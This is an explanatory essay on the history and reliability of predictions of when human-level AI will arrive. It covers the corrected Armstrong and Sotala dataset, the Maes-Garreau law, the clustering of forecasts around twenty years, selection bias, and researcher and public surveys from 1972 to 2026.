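Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, who both work on AI, were in the non-expert group. The expert group included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the 1970 *Life* article with the disputed Minsky quotation. Good, Kurzweil, Moravec, Rodney Brooks and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups because they had made several predictions and argued for them in different ways.

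Grace thought that "expert authority" and real expertise overlapped a good deal, but not enough to learn much about experts from the comparison. Repeated names made up only a little over 10% of the data, and about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, though another thirty were doubtful for other reasons. Mixing up two groups also tends to make them look more alike than they are, so the mistake could have produced the similarity that Armstrong and Sotala reported.

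Predictions based on authority turned out to look much like predictions based on something else. Grace thought this unsurprising, because whether people give their reasons on a particular occasion is largely chance. Kurzweil's date, for example, hardly changes whether or not he mentions computer hardware.

Both authors agreed that the finding was wrong. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that he had coded the data one way and that a misunderstanding about what it meant had led to the false conclusion. He was embarrassed by the mistake but proud that they had shared the data, which allowed Grace to find the error. By then the spreadsheet had been public for nearly four years.

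### Comparison by group

Grace published her correction with a replacement for the faulty comparison, supplied by Armstrong. The replacement used four groups: people working on AGI, other AI researchers, futurists, and everyone else. The last column below gives median dates from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, which used the same groups but only predictions made since 2000.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
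|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups no longer look alike. AGI researchers and futurists gave similar, early dates, other AI researchers gave later ones, and people outside all three fields gave much later ones. If "expert" means anyone who works on AI, the experts gave much earlier dates than the outsiders, and they also disagreed among themselves. The earliest dates from AGI researchers and from other AI researchers were about five years apart, but the latest were at least sixty years apart.

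Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages for "others" would fit a group of eight people, one predicting AI in 10 to 25 years and four predicting it in more than 75. If two of those four had given earlier dates, the share predicting more than 75 years would have been 25% instead of 50%, almost the same as for AI researchers. The difference between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is somewhat better supported, since AI Impacts had 13 and 16 recent predictions to compare, though both samples are small.

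The table also can't show who is right. AI Impacts suggested that some groups might have better information or might be biased. Bias could arise even if everyone forecast honestly. Suppose a hundred students make unbiased but noisy guesses about when AGI will arrive, and the twenty with the earliest dates decide to work on it. The field will then consist of optimists. MIRI suspected that the whole collection leans towards optimists, and Taylor said the same of her own collection.

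### The cleaned dataset

AI Impacts had already been reworking the spreadsheet for other purposes, and Grace thought this was probably how she noticed the error. Its version, described in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, has 65 entries instead of 95. AI Impacts removed duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, entries that were not about general AI, and some data that seemed to come from a biased search. It also added a few predictions that Wang and Potter had missed.

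They also removed the summaries of large surveys. A 1970s survey of computer scientists by the AI researcher Donald Michie, for instance, had counted as one prediction, the same as a remark by a single journalist. Anonymous answers to a questionnaire also differ from public statements that people choose to make.

The median of Armstrong's estimates was 2030 both before and after this editing. The mean rose from 2040 to 2046, but a few extremely late predictions strongly affect it. The stable median is some evidence that the duplicates had not produced the overall pattern of dates. AI Impacts did not repeat the original tests on the new version, so it is unclear whether the editing would change the comparison of experts with amateurs.

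AI Impacts also replaced Armstrong's single year with two. The first is the latest year by which the forecaster seems to give AI less than a 50% chance of having arrived, and the second is the earliest year by which the forecaster seems to give it more than a 50% chance. A statement may supply one or both. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the first, and Good's 1965 statement would give only the second, 2000.

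Armstrong's rules and the AI Impacts method can give considerably different dates for the same prediction. Suppose that in 2000 one person says AI will come "in about 100 years" and another says "within about 100 years". They probably mean something similar. Armstrong's rules could turn the first prediction into 2100 and the second, read as a range, into 2050. The AI Impacts method gives 2100 as the more-likely-than-not year for both.

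But that method often records a date later than the person's real median date, because the entry depends partly on which year the person happened to be talking about. Someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 goes into the data under 3000, even if they expect it by 2050. Under this system the median more-likely-than-not year was 2037, seven years later than under Armstrong's. His choice of rules had moved the typical date by more than removing the bad entries did.

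The cleaned data also allowed a better comparison of old and new predictions. AI Impacts split them at the year 2000 and found that both sets put AI about equally far in the future. The share of forecasters expecting AI within any given number of years differed by no more than about 15 percentage points between the sets, which could easily be chance. All six predictions from before 1980, however, put AI less than the median of 30 years away. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time (½ multiplied by itself six times). The earliest forecasters were probably more optimistic than later ones, which the original comparison with failed predictions had not shown.

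### The evidence left after the correction

Sotala did not think the error overturned the paper's broader conclusion that AI experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive. He listed three other reasons for that conclusion: experts disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and psychology suggests that expertise is hard to develop in this area.

The disagreement is the strongest of these. If one researcher says 2030 and another says 2100, at least one of them must be wrong by 35 years or more. AI Impacts noted that the predictions span about a century, and took this as strong evidence that many of them are badly off. Some forecasters only seem to disagree because they were dating different events. When the AI researcher Nils Nilsson was asked when machines would be roughly as good as humans, he said he would instead answer when AI could do around 80% of human jobs. Another researcher,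 Pei Wang, had in mind a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people but need not have the same abilities. Armstrong's single column of dates doesn't show such differences, though they are unlikely to explain the whole range.

Wide disagreement shows that individual forecasts are unreliable, but the forecasts may still be useful as a group. If a hundred people guess the weight of an ox, most will be wrong by a good margin, but their median may be close. AI Impacts therefore judged predictions of AI to be less reliable than many other kinds of prediction but "still potentially fairly informative".

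Sotala's other two reasons are weaker. Past failures include only predictions whose dates have come, and the research on expertise covers similar tasks rather than this one. None of the three reasons involves comparing experts with other people. This dataset therefore no longer supports either the claim that experts add nothing or the claim that they add something. Grace thought that sorting the forecasters properly and repeating the comparison would be straightforward, but she had no time to do it. Even then, the result would show only whether experts give different dates, not whether their dates are better.

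The faulty finding had already spread by the time she corrected it. The abstract of a 2015 reprint, Armstrong and Sotala's *How we're predicting AI*, says that expert predictions are "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats this as the study's result, almost nine years after both authors had given it up. DeepMind was arguing that people should be uncertain about timelines, and the disagreement among experts would have been enough to support that. A review published by RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues' *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), is more careful, citing the study only for the tendency of predictions to place AGI 15 to 25 years away and warning that the dataset is small.

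## Suspected biases: lifetimes, twenty years and who speaks

Armstrong and Sotala also used the dataset to test two popular ideas, that people predict human-level AI will arrive just before their own deaths and that they predict it will arrive in about twenty years. Neither test depends on who counts as an expert, so the misread column does not affect them. A third suspicion, that most predictions come from people who expect AI soon, is harder to test with a collection of predictions because it leaves out people who made no prediction.

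### The Maes-Garreau law

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk in Linz called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds onto computers. She found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted when this would be possible, and compared their dates with the years in which they would turn seventy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who was there, wrote that the years matched for every one of them, so each expected the technology "just in the nick of time". Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints his account.

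Maes did not write up the talk or keep her data. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine turned the story into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on the blog The Technium. He defined the Maes-Garreau point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. According to his law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall no later than that date. The law is also named after Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope among people waiting for the singularity.

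Kelly gathered predictions of the singularity himself and found that about half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, on the generous assumption that everyone lives to 100. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity. That date supports the law under Kelly's assumption, but it falls 27 years after Maes's cut-off of age seventy.

Critics also objected to the list itself. It gave 2004 as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's date, although he had spread his probability over the whole century and beyond. It gave 2070 for Minsky, who had also said "5 to 500" years. It left out Turing and Good, as well as several well-known people who expected superintelligence long after their own deaths but did not call it a singularity.

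Besides fear of death, such a pattern could arise because, as Kelly thought, people find it hard to imagine the world after they die, so they expect whatever they can imagine to happen within their lifetimes.

### Within a lifetime or at the end of it

Kelly's law is much easier to satisfy than Maes's observation. Taken literally, any predicted date before the forecaster's death satisfies it, so a thirty-year-old who expects AI next year is evidence for it. The median prediction in the cleaned dataset was about thirty years ahead, so about half of fifty-year-olds who expect to live to eighty would predict AI within their lifetimes even if they never thought about their own deaths.

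In a comment on *AI timeline predictions*, Sotala reported that 31 of 65 predicted dates fell before the forecaster's expected death and 34 fell after it, assuming everyone lives to eighty. Younger forecasters were more likely to expect AI in their lifetimes, but they also had more years left to live.

Maes had noticed, more specifically, that the dates fell close to the end of the forecasters' own lives. To test this, Armstrong and Sotala measured the gap between the predicted date and the forecaster's expected death for 55 predictions. Only 12 (22%) of the dates were within five years of the expected death, before or after.

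An earlier version of the test used one prediction per person and found that 6 out of 37 (16%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Sotala published all 37 gaps, which run from 41 years before expected death to 184 years after. The median gap is two years after death, which means only that these people, as a group, gave AI about as long as they had left to live. The law requires most of the gaps to be small, and they are not. Of the 37 predictions, 29 fall within 41 years of expected death on either side. If those 29 were spread evenly over that range, about four would fall within five years of expected death, compared with the six that did.

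There is a slight hint of what Maes saw. Seven of the predicted dates fall in the ten years before the predictor's expected death, three in the ten years before that, and five in the ten years after. With numbers this small, two or three people could account for the difference.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a different test, which doesn't require estimating how long anyone will live. If everyone predicted AI for the year they turned eighty, a thirty-year-old would put it fifty years away and a seventy-year-old ten years away, and the correlation between age and predicted time to AI would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, so older people expected AI sooner by only a negligible amount.

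The two tests together rule out the law as a description of how most people date human-level AI, but they could easily miss a weaker effect. With 50 or 60 predictions, chance alone could hide a true correlation of −0.25, and a few very late dates can obscure a pattern in the rest. A minority of forecasters could be following the law exactly without the tests detecting it.

The tests also looked at predictions of human-level AI, whereas Maes asked about copying minds, which might save the forecaster's life. Human-level AI does not obviously save anyone, so AI Impacts thinks the law may hold for mind copying and the singularity even though it fails for human-level AI. Maes's original result can't be checked without her data.

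Wishful thinking in general is harder to rule out. People who hope that AI will save them have no reason to prefer a date just before their death to one twenty years earlier, which would be safer. The better evidence against wishful thinking is that about half the forecasters expected to be dead when AI arrived. AI Impacts also suggested testing whether people who think AI will be good for society expect it sooner.

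### Always twenty years away

The twenty-year pattern has better support. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Half of the predictions of 75 years or less fall between 15 and 30 years ahead. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites this cluster as a clear finding.

The evidence for a peak at 15 to 25 years is still weaker than it looks. Armstrong started with a stereotype of 20 to 30 years, saw that it did not quite fit, and noticed that 15 to 25 would. A range chosen after looking at the graph will usually seem to contain a lot of predictions. His rules may also have added to the peak, because "within forty years", read as a range, goes into the data as twenty years. The 95 predictions also include duplicates that AI Impacts later removed.

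Later surveys give similar intervals, though. Müller and Bostrom's respondents put a weaker form of HLMI about 27 years ahead, Grace and colleagues' respondents put a stricter form 24 years ahead, and the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel put AGI 24 years ahead, if it comes this century. The predicted dates may have moved later partly because each survey's definition was harder to meet than the last.

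The usual explanation is that twenty years suits the forecaster. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, calls two decades "a sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change", soon enough to get attention and far enough away that several unknown breakthroughs could happen first. An earlier date is easier to challenge, because a technology that will change the world in under fifteen years probably exists already as a laboratory prototype. Twenty years may also be about as long as the forecaster has left to work, which limits the damage to their reputation if they are wrong. Armstrong similarly argues that the forecaster gets credit for raising the problem and has retired by the time the prediction fails.

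The career part of this explanation can be tested. A researcher of 35 has thirty years until retirement and one of 60 has five, so older researchers could safely name much nearer dates. Age and time to AI would then have a strong negative correlation, but AI Impacts looked for one and did not find it. People may still choose twenty years because it sounds right, without working out when they will retire.

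It is also too easy to invent a motive for any date people give. Grace raised this worry in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book, and asked readers which date a purely selfish forecaster would choose. One replied that economists rarely forecast more than five years ahead, and that several wrong forecasts seldom hurt their careers because economists can draw attention to the ones they got right. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought thirty years was longer than necessary, since people would have forgotten the prediction well before then. If both are right, a selfish forecaster could do well by predicting five or ten years, so self-interest does not explain why predictions cluster around twenty.

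### When the same answer can be right every year

People often treat the receding date as proof of bias. Bostrom writes that since the 1940s the expected arrival has moved back by one year per year. But a forecaster could honestly give the same answer every time. Suppose that AI depends on a discovery that could come in any year, with the same chance *p* each year. The chance that it has not come after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a median of twenty years, this has to equal one half when *n* is 20:

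(1 − *p*)²⁰ = ½, so *p* = 1 − (½)^(1/20) ≈ 3.4%

A person who believed this in 1965 would have given 1985 as the median date. In 1985, with no AI, the chance for each coming year would still be 3.4%, so the median would move to 2005, and in 2005 it would move to 2025. Similarly, a radioactive atom with a half-life of twenty years always has a 50% chance of decaying in the next twenty, however long it has already lasted.

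The chance of sixty years passing without AI would be ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%, which is unlikely but no more so than three tails in a row. The number of people who gave the twenty-year answer during those sixty years doesn't change this chance, because they were all predicting the same event.

The same defence does not work for short intervals. Elon Musk said nearly every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving Teslas were about a year away. If each statement meant a 50% chance of arrival within the year, the chance of ten misses in a row was about one in a thousand.

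Repeating "twenty years" without new evidence makes sense only if the forecaster is certain that the yearly chance is 3.4%, and nobody had good grounds for that certainty. Suppose that in 1965 someone thought the yearly chance was equally likely to be 3.4% or 0.5%. Sixty years without AI has a probability of 12.5% in the first case and 74% in the second. By 2025 that person should give the higher figure only a 14% chance of being right (12.5 ÷ (12.5 + 74)), and their overall chance for the next year should have fallen from about 2% to 0.9%. The median date would then be more than a century away. A forecaster who started out unsure therefore needs evidence that AI is getting closer to justify still saying "twenty years".

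A commenter on *to what extent is your agi timeline bimodal or otherwise*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that the expected wait stays the same only if the chance of AGI arriving stays constant over time. Someone might expect AGI before 2050 but also think that, if it hasn't come by then, it must be impossible or need much more advanced technology. That person's predicted date should jump further into the future if 2050 passes without AGI.

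Tom Davidson built this kind of learning into a 2021 forecast for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He imagined a person who had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much work and computing had gone into AI research and that there was still no AGI. Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* gives his central estimate as an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, or roughly half a percent a year. The estimate is low partly because his imaginary person knows nothing about what existing AI systems can do.

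How a predicted date should move over time also depends on what AI still needs. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind" (a lot of hard work and money) from "insight" (new ideas that nobody can schedule). If only grind is left, a project that was twenty years away in 2000 should have been ten years away in 2010, and a forecaster who still said twenty was getting something wrong. If AI needs an insight, it is more reasonable to assume a constant chance of success each year. They found that many people who predicted AI from the growth of computing power treated it as pure grind without showing that no insight was needed.

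Even if AI does need an insight, the chance of finding it in a given year may not stay constant. That chance should have risen as researchers put far more money and computing into the search, so a forecaster who gave the same interval in 2026 as in 2006 would need to explain why the extra resources had made no difference.

### Who makes the predictions

In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts expects optimists to be more likely to go into AI, and the most optimistic of those to be more likely to work on AGI. This self-selection can make a collection of predictions too early even if no individual forecaster is biased by hope or career.

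This matters because the groups are unequally represented. About 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those at AGI researchers in particular. These two groups also made 29 of the 41 public statements since 2000.

AI Impacts estimated the selection bias from the differences between groups. AGI researchers' median date was about two decades earlier than other AI researchers', and people outside the field gave dates several decades later still. AI Impacts reasoned that the bias is probably no larger than these gaps, and that most of the error should lie with the smaller, selected group, because losing a few optimists would not much change the average of the larger group they left. It concluded that predictions as a whole are probably too early "by roughly decades".

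Who chooses to speak may also bias the predictions. According to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, people who expect AI soon are more worried or excited about it and so talk about it more, and publishers prefer alarming books. People also tend to say what they think others don't already believe, which favours both very early and very late dates.

Some of the bias comes from how people phrase and record predictions. The original dataset recorded Kurzweil's bet with Kapor about the 2029 Turing test as a prediction by Kurzweil but not by Kapor, who had bet the other way. AI Impacts also imagines ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, because the others have no reason to. A collector would find five predictions with a median in the 2020s,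 although the median for all ten authors is about 2050.

Surveys should suffer less from this bias, because people usually answer questionnaires anonymously, with little effort, and before they know all the questions. AI Impacts estimated the effect by comparing surveys with public statements, and found that survey dates were later by less than a decade, "at a very rough estimate". In *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, Grace gives the difference as 0 to 23 years for similar groups. The comparison does not measure any bias that surveys and statements share, such as optimists' greater interest in joining the field.

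Nils Nilsson pointed out that AI researchers remember the field's embarrassing predictions and try to stay respectable, for instance by concentrating on narrow problems. This could bias them in the other direction, making their public dates later than their private ones.

### The estimate of "decades" in 2026

The estimate that pooled dates are decades too early was the least certain part of this argument. The median for all statements since 2000 was 2042. Using the median for AI researchers outside AGI instead gives 2051, a correction of only nine years. A correction of several decades would be justified only if the true date is closer to those given by the "others", whose median was 2101, and there were only six of them.

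AI Impacts acknowledged that expertise could explain the same differences. If AGI research really was promising, the people closest to it would have been the first to see that. Selection by optimism can explain why AGI researchers disagree with others, but it does not show which group is right, or even that the researchers are too optimistic. Suppose, in the example of the hundred students, that the median guess is 2080 and AGI arrives in 2045. The twenty who guessed earliest and went into AGI research, with a median of perhaps 2050, would be much closer than the class as a whole.

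Progress in 2025 and 2026 makes this second possibility more likely than it seemed when AI Impacts was writing. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and has proved important new theorems. People who thought human-level AI was a century away had little reason to expect either by 2026. The AGI researchers' median of 2033 and the futurists' of 2031 have not yet passed, and both look more plausible than they did. Adding twenty or thirty years to the pooled date of 2042, as the estimate seemed to warrant, would have put human-level AI in the 2060s or 2070s and made the present pace of progress more surprising.

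Newer forecasts also allow a more direct comparison between AI experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters earn the title on questions mostly unrelated to AI, so enthusiasm for the field should have little influence on who becomes one. If working on AI attracted people whose dates were decades too early, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel should expect AGI long before the superforecasters do. In 2026 the experts expected it three years later than the superforecasters did. The superforecasters may have taken their dates partly from the experts, and the panel's experts differ from the AGI researchers in the old dataset, so some selection could remain, though a difference of decades would be hard to hide.

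Selection probably still affects which forecasts the public hears. Even without a commercial motive, people who expect AI within a few years have more reason to write about it than people who expect it in 2060. A correction in years, estimated from forecasts that looked decades ahead, doesn't help with these short-range predictions. Adding even one decade to a prediction of 2029 would more than quadruple the wait. It is more useful to ask how many people with similar knowledge could have made a prediction, and what those who didn't would have said.

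## Surveys of AI researchers and the public since 1972

Researchers can use surveys to collect dates from people who would never publish a prediction. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), updated until January 2024, lists 20 surveys on the timing of human-level AI. Some had only a few dozen respondents, and each organiser described the event differently. Twelve of the surveys produced a year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and those years range from 2035 to 2074.

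### Michie's survey of 1972

In 1972, Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists working in or near AI when there would be a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Fewer than a third expected one by 1992, almost a third chose 2022, and the rest thought it would take longer. The median answer was 50 years, but this is only a rough figure because the options were so far apart. Someone who expected such a system in 2010, for example, had to pick either 20 years or 50.

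These answers were far more cautious than the famous statements of the time. Most of Michie's respondents did not expect human-level AI even by 1992, seven years after the date Herbert Simon had predicted. AI Impacts remarks that this conflicts with the common belief that early predictions were shockingly optimistic.

Michie's survey is also some of the best evidence that optimists were more likely to make public predictions. The six public predictions from before 1980 in AI Impacts' cleaned dataset all put human-level AI less than 30 years away. Michie's typical respondent put it about 20 years further off than that, a much bigger difference than the decade or less that AI Impacts estimated between surveys and public statements in general. Six predictions are very few, but Simon and Minsky were probably among the most optimistic AI researchers of 1970.

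No system clearly fitted Michie's description by the end of 2022, although ChatGPT came out that November. His respondents' predictions were still much closer than Simon's.

### Small polls, 2005 to 2013

Surveys became common only in the 2000s, and at first the organisers mostly asked people who were easy to reach. In 2005 William Bainbridge asked 26 contributors to a series of reports on emerging technologies when people would have the computing power and knowledge to build machines equivalent to the human brain. Few of them worked on AI, and their median answer was 2085. A year later, the typical participant at the AI@50 conference thought computers would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

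People with a special interest in AGI gave earlier dates. In 2007 an enthusiast named Klein got answers from 888 people, apparently his acquaintances, and their median date for AI surpassing human intelligence fell between 2030 and 2050. In 2009, 21 people at an AGI conference gave 2040 as the median date for a machine that passes the Turing test. At a 2011 conference on the effects of AGI, 35 people gave 2050 for human-level machine intelligence.

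AI Impacts warns that AGI researchers may be too optimistic, both because optimists choose the field and because people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. The second bias could affect even researchers who had no particular hopes for the field when they entered it.

The earliest date in this group, a median of 2035, came from Kruel's interviews in 2011 and 2012 with 37 people, about half of whom worked on AGI. He asked only about AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, which could arrive well before a machine that matches people at everything. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI has arguably already passed human level at solving mathematical problems. The event Kruel described may therefore happen before 2035, even if the events in the other polls happen later.

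Müller and Bostrom combined four such groups in 2012 and 2013 and got a median of 2040 for the weaker form of HLMI. Besides the AGI conference participants and the most-cited authors, they polled 43 people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, whose median was 2048, and 26 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, whose median was 2050. AI Impacts lists 2040 instead of 2050 for the most-cited authors, and seems to have copied the figure for all 170 respondents into the wrong row. The combined median was early mainly because the AGI conference participants were the largest group and gave the earliest dates.

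The economist Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI specialists how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. About half said 5–10%, and almost none gave a higher figure. At 10% every twenty years, getting all the way to human level would take 200 years. Only one of the six who commented on the pace had seen it increase. Hanson's method is attractive because specialists know more about what has happened in their field than about what will happen.

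Grace and colleagues used a method similar to Hanson's in 2023 and got a very different result. They asked researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they started working in it, then projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years to human level. This time 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and only 17% said the first half. Hanson's result may be due to his small number of respondents. His respondents were also describing two decades that mostly preceded the success of deep learning, so even an accurate account of the past would have been a poor guide to the next ten years.

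### The AI Impacts surveys and others since 2016

In 2016 AI Impacts and its collaborators began surveying people who had recently published at leading conferences, which brought in many researchers who would never attend a meeting about AGI. That year 352 authors from two machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, responded. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061.

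AI Impacts' date is 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's, but this does not mean that researchers had become more pessimistic. AI Impacts used a stricter definition of HLMI and surveyed different people, and nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the gap.

Other surveys of researchers over the next few years gave similar dates. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh surveyed 200 AI experts, whose median was 2061, and 101 robotics experts, whose median was 2065. Gruetzemacher's 2018 survey of 164 people at three AI conferences gave 2074. The research group GovAI surveyed 296 researchers in 2019, and the date was 2059. AI Impacts repeated its survey between June and August 2022 with 738 respondents, and the date was 2060.

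For six years, surveys with different organisers and somewhat different questions gave similar dates, around 2060 or a little later. The expected wait shortened from 45 years to 38 over that time, contrary to the joke that AI is always the same distance away. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because three of the surveys recruited authors from the same two conferences and a fourth drew partly on one of them.

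The October 2023 survey was the largest so far, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. Grace and colleagues put the new date for HLMI at 2047. The date for full automation of labor, which has always been more than sixty years later than the HLMI date, fell from 2164 to 2116.

Some researchers disliked the questionnaire. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich objects that some questions told respondents to assume HLMI will eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. This matters more for the answers about risk than for the dates, because someone who doubted that HLMI would ever arrive could still answer the timing question with a low probability or a very distant year.

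AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers, but did not post the report until September 2026. The 21-month delay is a serious weakness in a field that moves this fast. In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one, so a policymaker who read their review learned what researchers had thought two and a half years earlier. Todd uses the 2024 survey mainly to show how badly researchers misjudged AI's progress in mathematics.

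Surveys also ask researchers about their attitudes to AI. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the respondents to one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A person can want to slow down because they expect powerful AI soon or because they are unsure when it will come, so this answer does not necessarily imply an early date.

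### The drop of thirteen years

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. In that second period, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, many prominent people signed two public letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss how to regulate it.

The sample had also changed, as AI Impacts invited authors from two venues in 2022 and from six in 2023. Who responds can affect the results. In all three surveys, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. But Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two, so the new venues cannot explain much of the drop. The wording cannot explain much of it either, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes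 the questions as nearly identical to those of 2022.

Chance is also an unlikely explanation. In both surveys, half of the respondents named a year for a given probability, and the other half gave a probability for a given year. Among those who named years, Grace and colleagues found a difference between 2022 and 2023 that would arise by chance only about once in ten thousand surveys if nothing had changed. Asking for probabilities tends to produce later dates, but in 2023 even the half asked that way put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 for the whole sample in 2022.

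The change of opinion was therefore real, though it sounds larger in years than in probabilities. The 2022 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives 33% by 2047:

10% + (2047 − 2029) ÷ (2060 − 2029) × 40% ≈ 33%

The real curve probably rose faster at first and then flattened, so the figure for 2047 may have been somewhat higher. In 2023, respondents as a group gave HLMI by 2047 a 50% chance, up from somewhat less than 50%. When a forecast is spread over more than a century, a moderate change in probability can move the median date by many years.

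The forecasts for individual tasks changed little. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in both years, such as folding laundry and writing a song that could pass for a famous artist's. The expected date moved one year earlier on average, but for 11 tasks it moved later. If ChatGPT had convinced researchers that AI was progressing much faster, one might expect these dates to have moved much earlier too.

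Part of this difference comes from comparing short waits with long ones. If researchers expected in 2022 that a task would be possible in 2032, and in 2023 that it would be possible in 2031, the wait would have fallen from ten years to eight, or by 20%. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, or by 35%, which is a larger fall but not thirteen times as large.

Researchers do not seem to work out a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by adding up the tasks that remain. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, although the date for HLMI was earlier. One reason for the later task dates may be that AI Impacts kept every task in the questionnaire, including any that AI could arguably do already. For example, a respondent who is not quite satisfied with existing translation software might answer "in a few years" in every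 survey, which means a later year each time.

The forecasts for full automation of labor raise similar doubts. The predicted date was 2136 in 2016, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. It moved later between 2016 and 2022 even though AI did not get further from automating all jobs. People dating an event about a century or more away probably have little to go on, so swings of several decades may mean very little.

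### What the drop implies about earlier answers

A good forecaster may still make a large revision after a real surprise, and if ChatGPT was one, researchers were right to change their minds. But they should have allowed for some chance of such a surprise when they answered in 2022. OpenAI had released GPT-3, an earlier language model, two years before, and anyone who followed language models closely already knew that they could write fluent text and were improving quickly as they grew. Many respondents worked on other parts of AI and may have given the question little thought until their colleagues were discussing it.

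Social pressure may also have contributed. Nils Nilsson had suggested that AI researchers are cautious because they want to look respectable, and in 2023 it became much more respectable to expect powerful AI soon. Respondents usually answer anonymously, so few would have needed to hide their opinions, but colleagues also influence what people believe. The published results do not show how much of the drop came from evidence about AI and how much from changes in what other researchers were saying.

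The steady date of about 2060 now looks more like a shared habit than a well-supported estimate. The 2047 date also calls for caution, because respondents gave it before AI started writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. The estimate had already shifted by thirteen years after one eventful year, so it could easily have shifted again.

Researchers' opinions about what would follow HLMI were more stable than their estimates of when machines would overtake people. Grace and colleagues described the argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. They asked how likely this was to be broadly correct, and the median answer was "even chance", as in 2016 and 2022.

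### Experts and the public

Walsh's 2017 survey also included 548 non-expert newspaper readers, who expected human-level AI much sooner than the experts did. Their median date for a 50% chance of it was 2039, compared with 2061 for the AI experts and 2065 for the robotics experts. Their date for a 90% chance was 2060, a year before the AI experts' date for a 50% chance. They were also more certain, with 34 years between their 10% and 90% dates, compared with 74 years for the AI experts.

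American adults gave an even earlier date in a survey that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe reported in 2019. The respondents' combined answers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2026, 35 years before the date AI Impacts had obtained from researchers in 2016. Zhang and Dafoe used an easier definition, in which machines do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person, but the public would probably have given an earlier date than researchers with any definition, as Walsh's readers did.

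The public may have judged AI by demonstrations and the news, whereas researchers saw how often it failed. If so, the researchers had better reasons for their date, though it was not necessarily more accurate. The American public's date is about to pass, and machines still cannot do most physical jobs. But the date Walsh's readers chose looks more plausible today than in 2017, and more plausible than the experts' 2061. They may have been lucky, since they could hardly have known enough about the technology to foresee that progress would speed up.

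A 2026 survey reversed the order on a narrower question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The reason may simply be that few people outside the field follow how fast AI has been improving at long software tasks, though the public may also have become more sceptical of AI since 2018. Someone who expects human-like machines soon because of films and news stories can still underestimate what AI can already do with code.

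Forecasts from people who deal with AI professionally but don't build it are another useful comparison. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed 111 such people. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes them as "actually responsible for national security". Their median best guess for AGI was 2032, and the median respondent was 90% confident that it would arrive by 2040, according to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*.

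| Survey | Who answered | Event | Median or 50% date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
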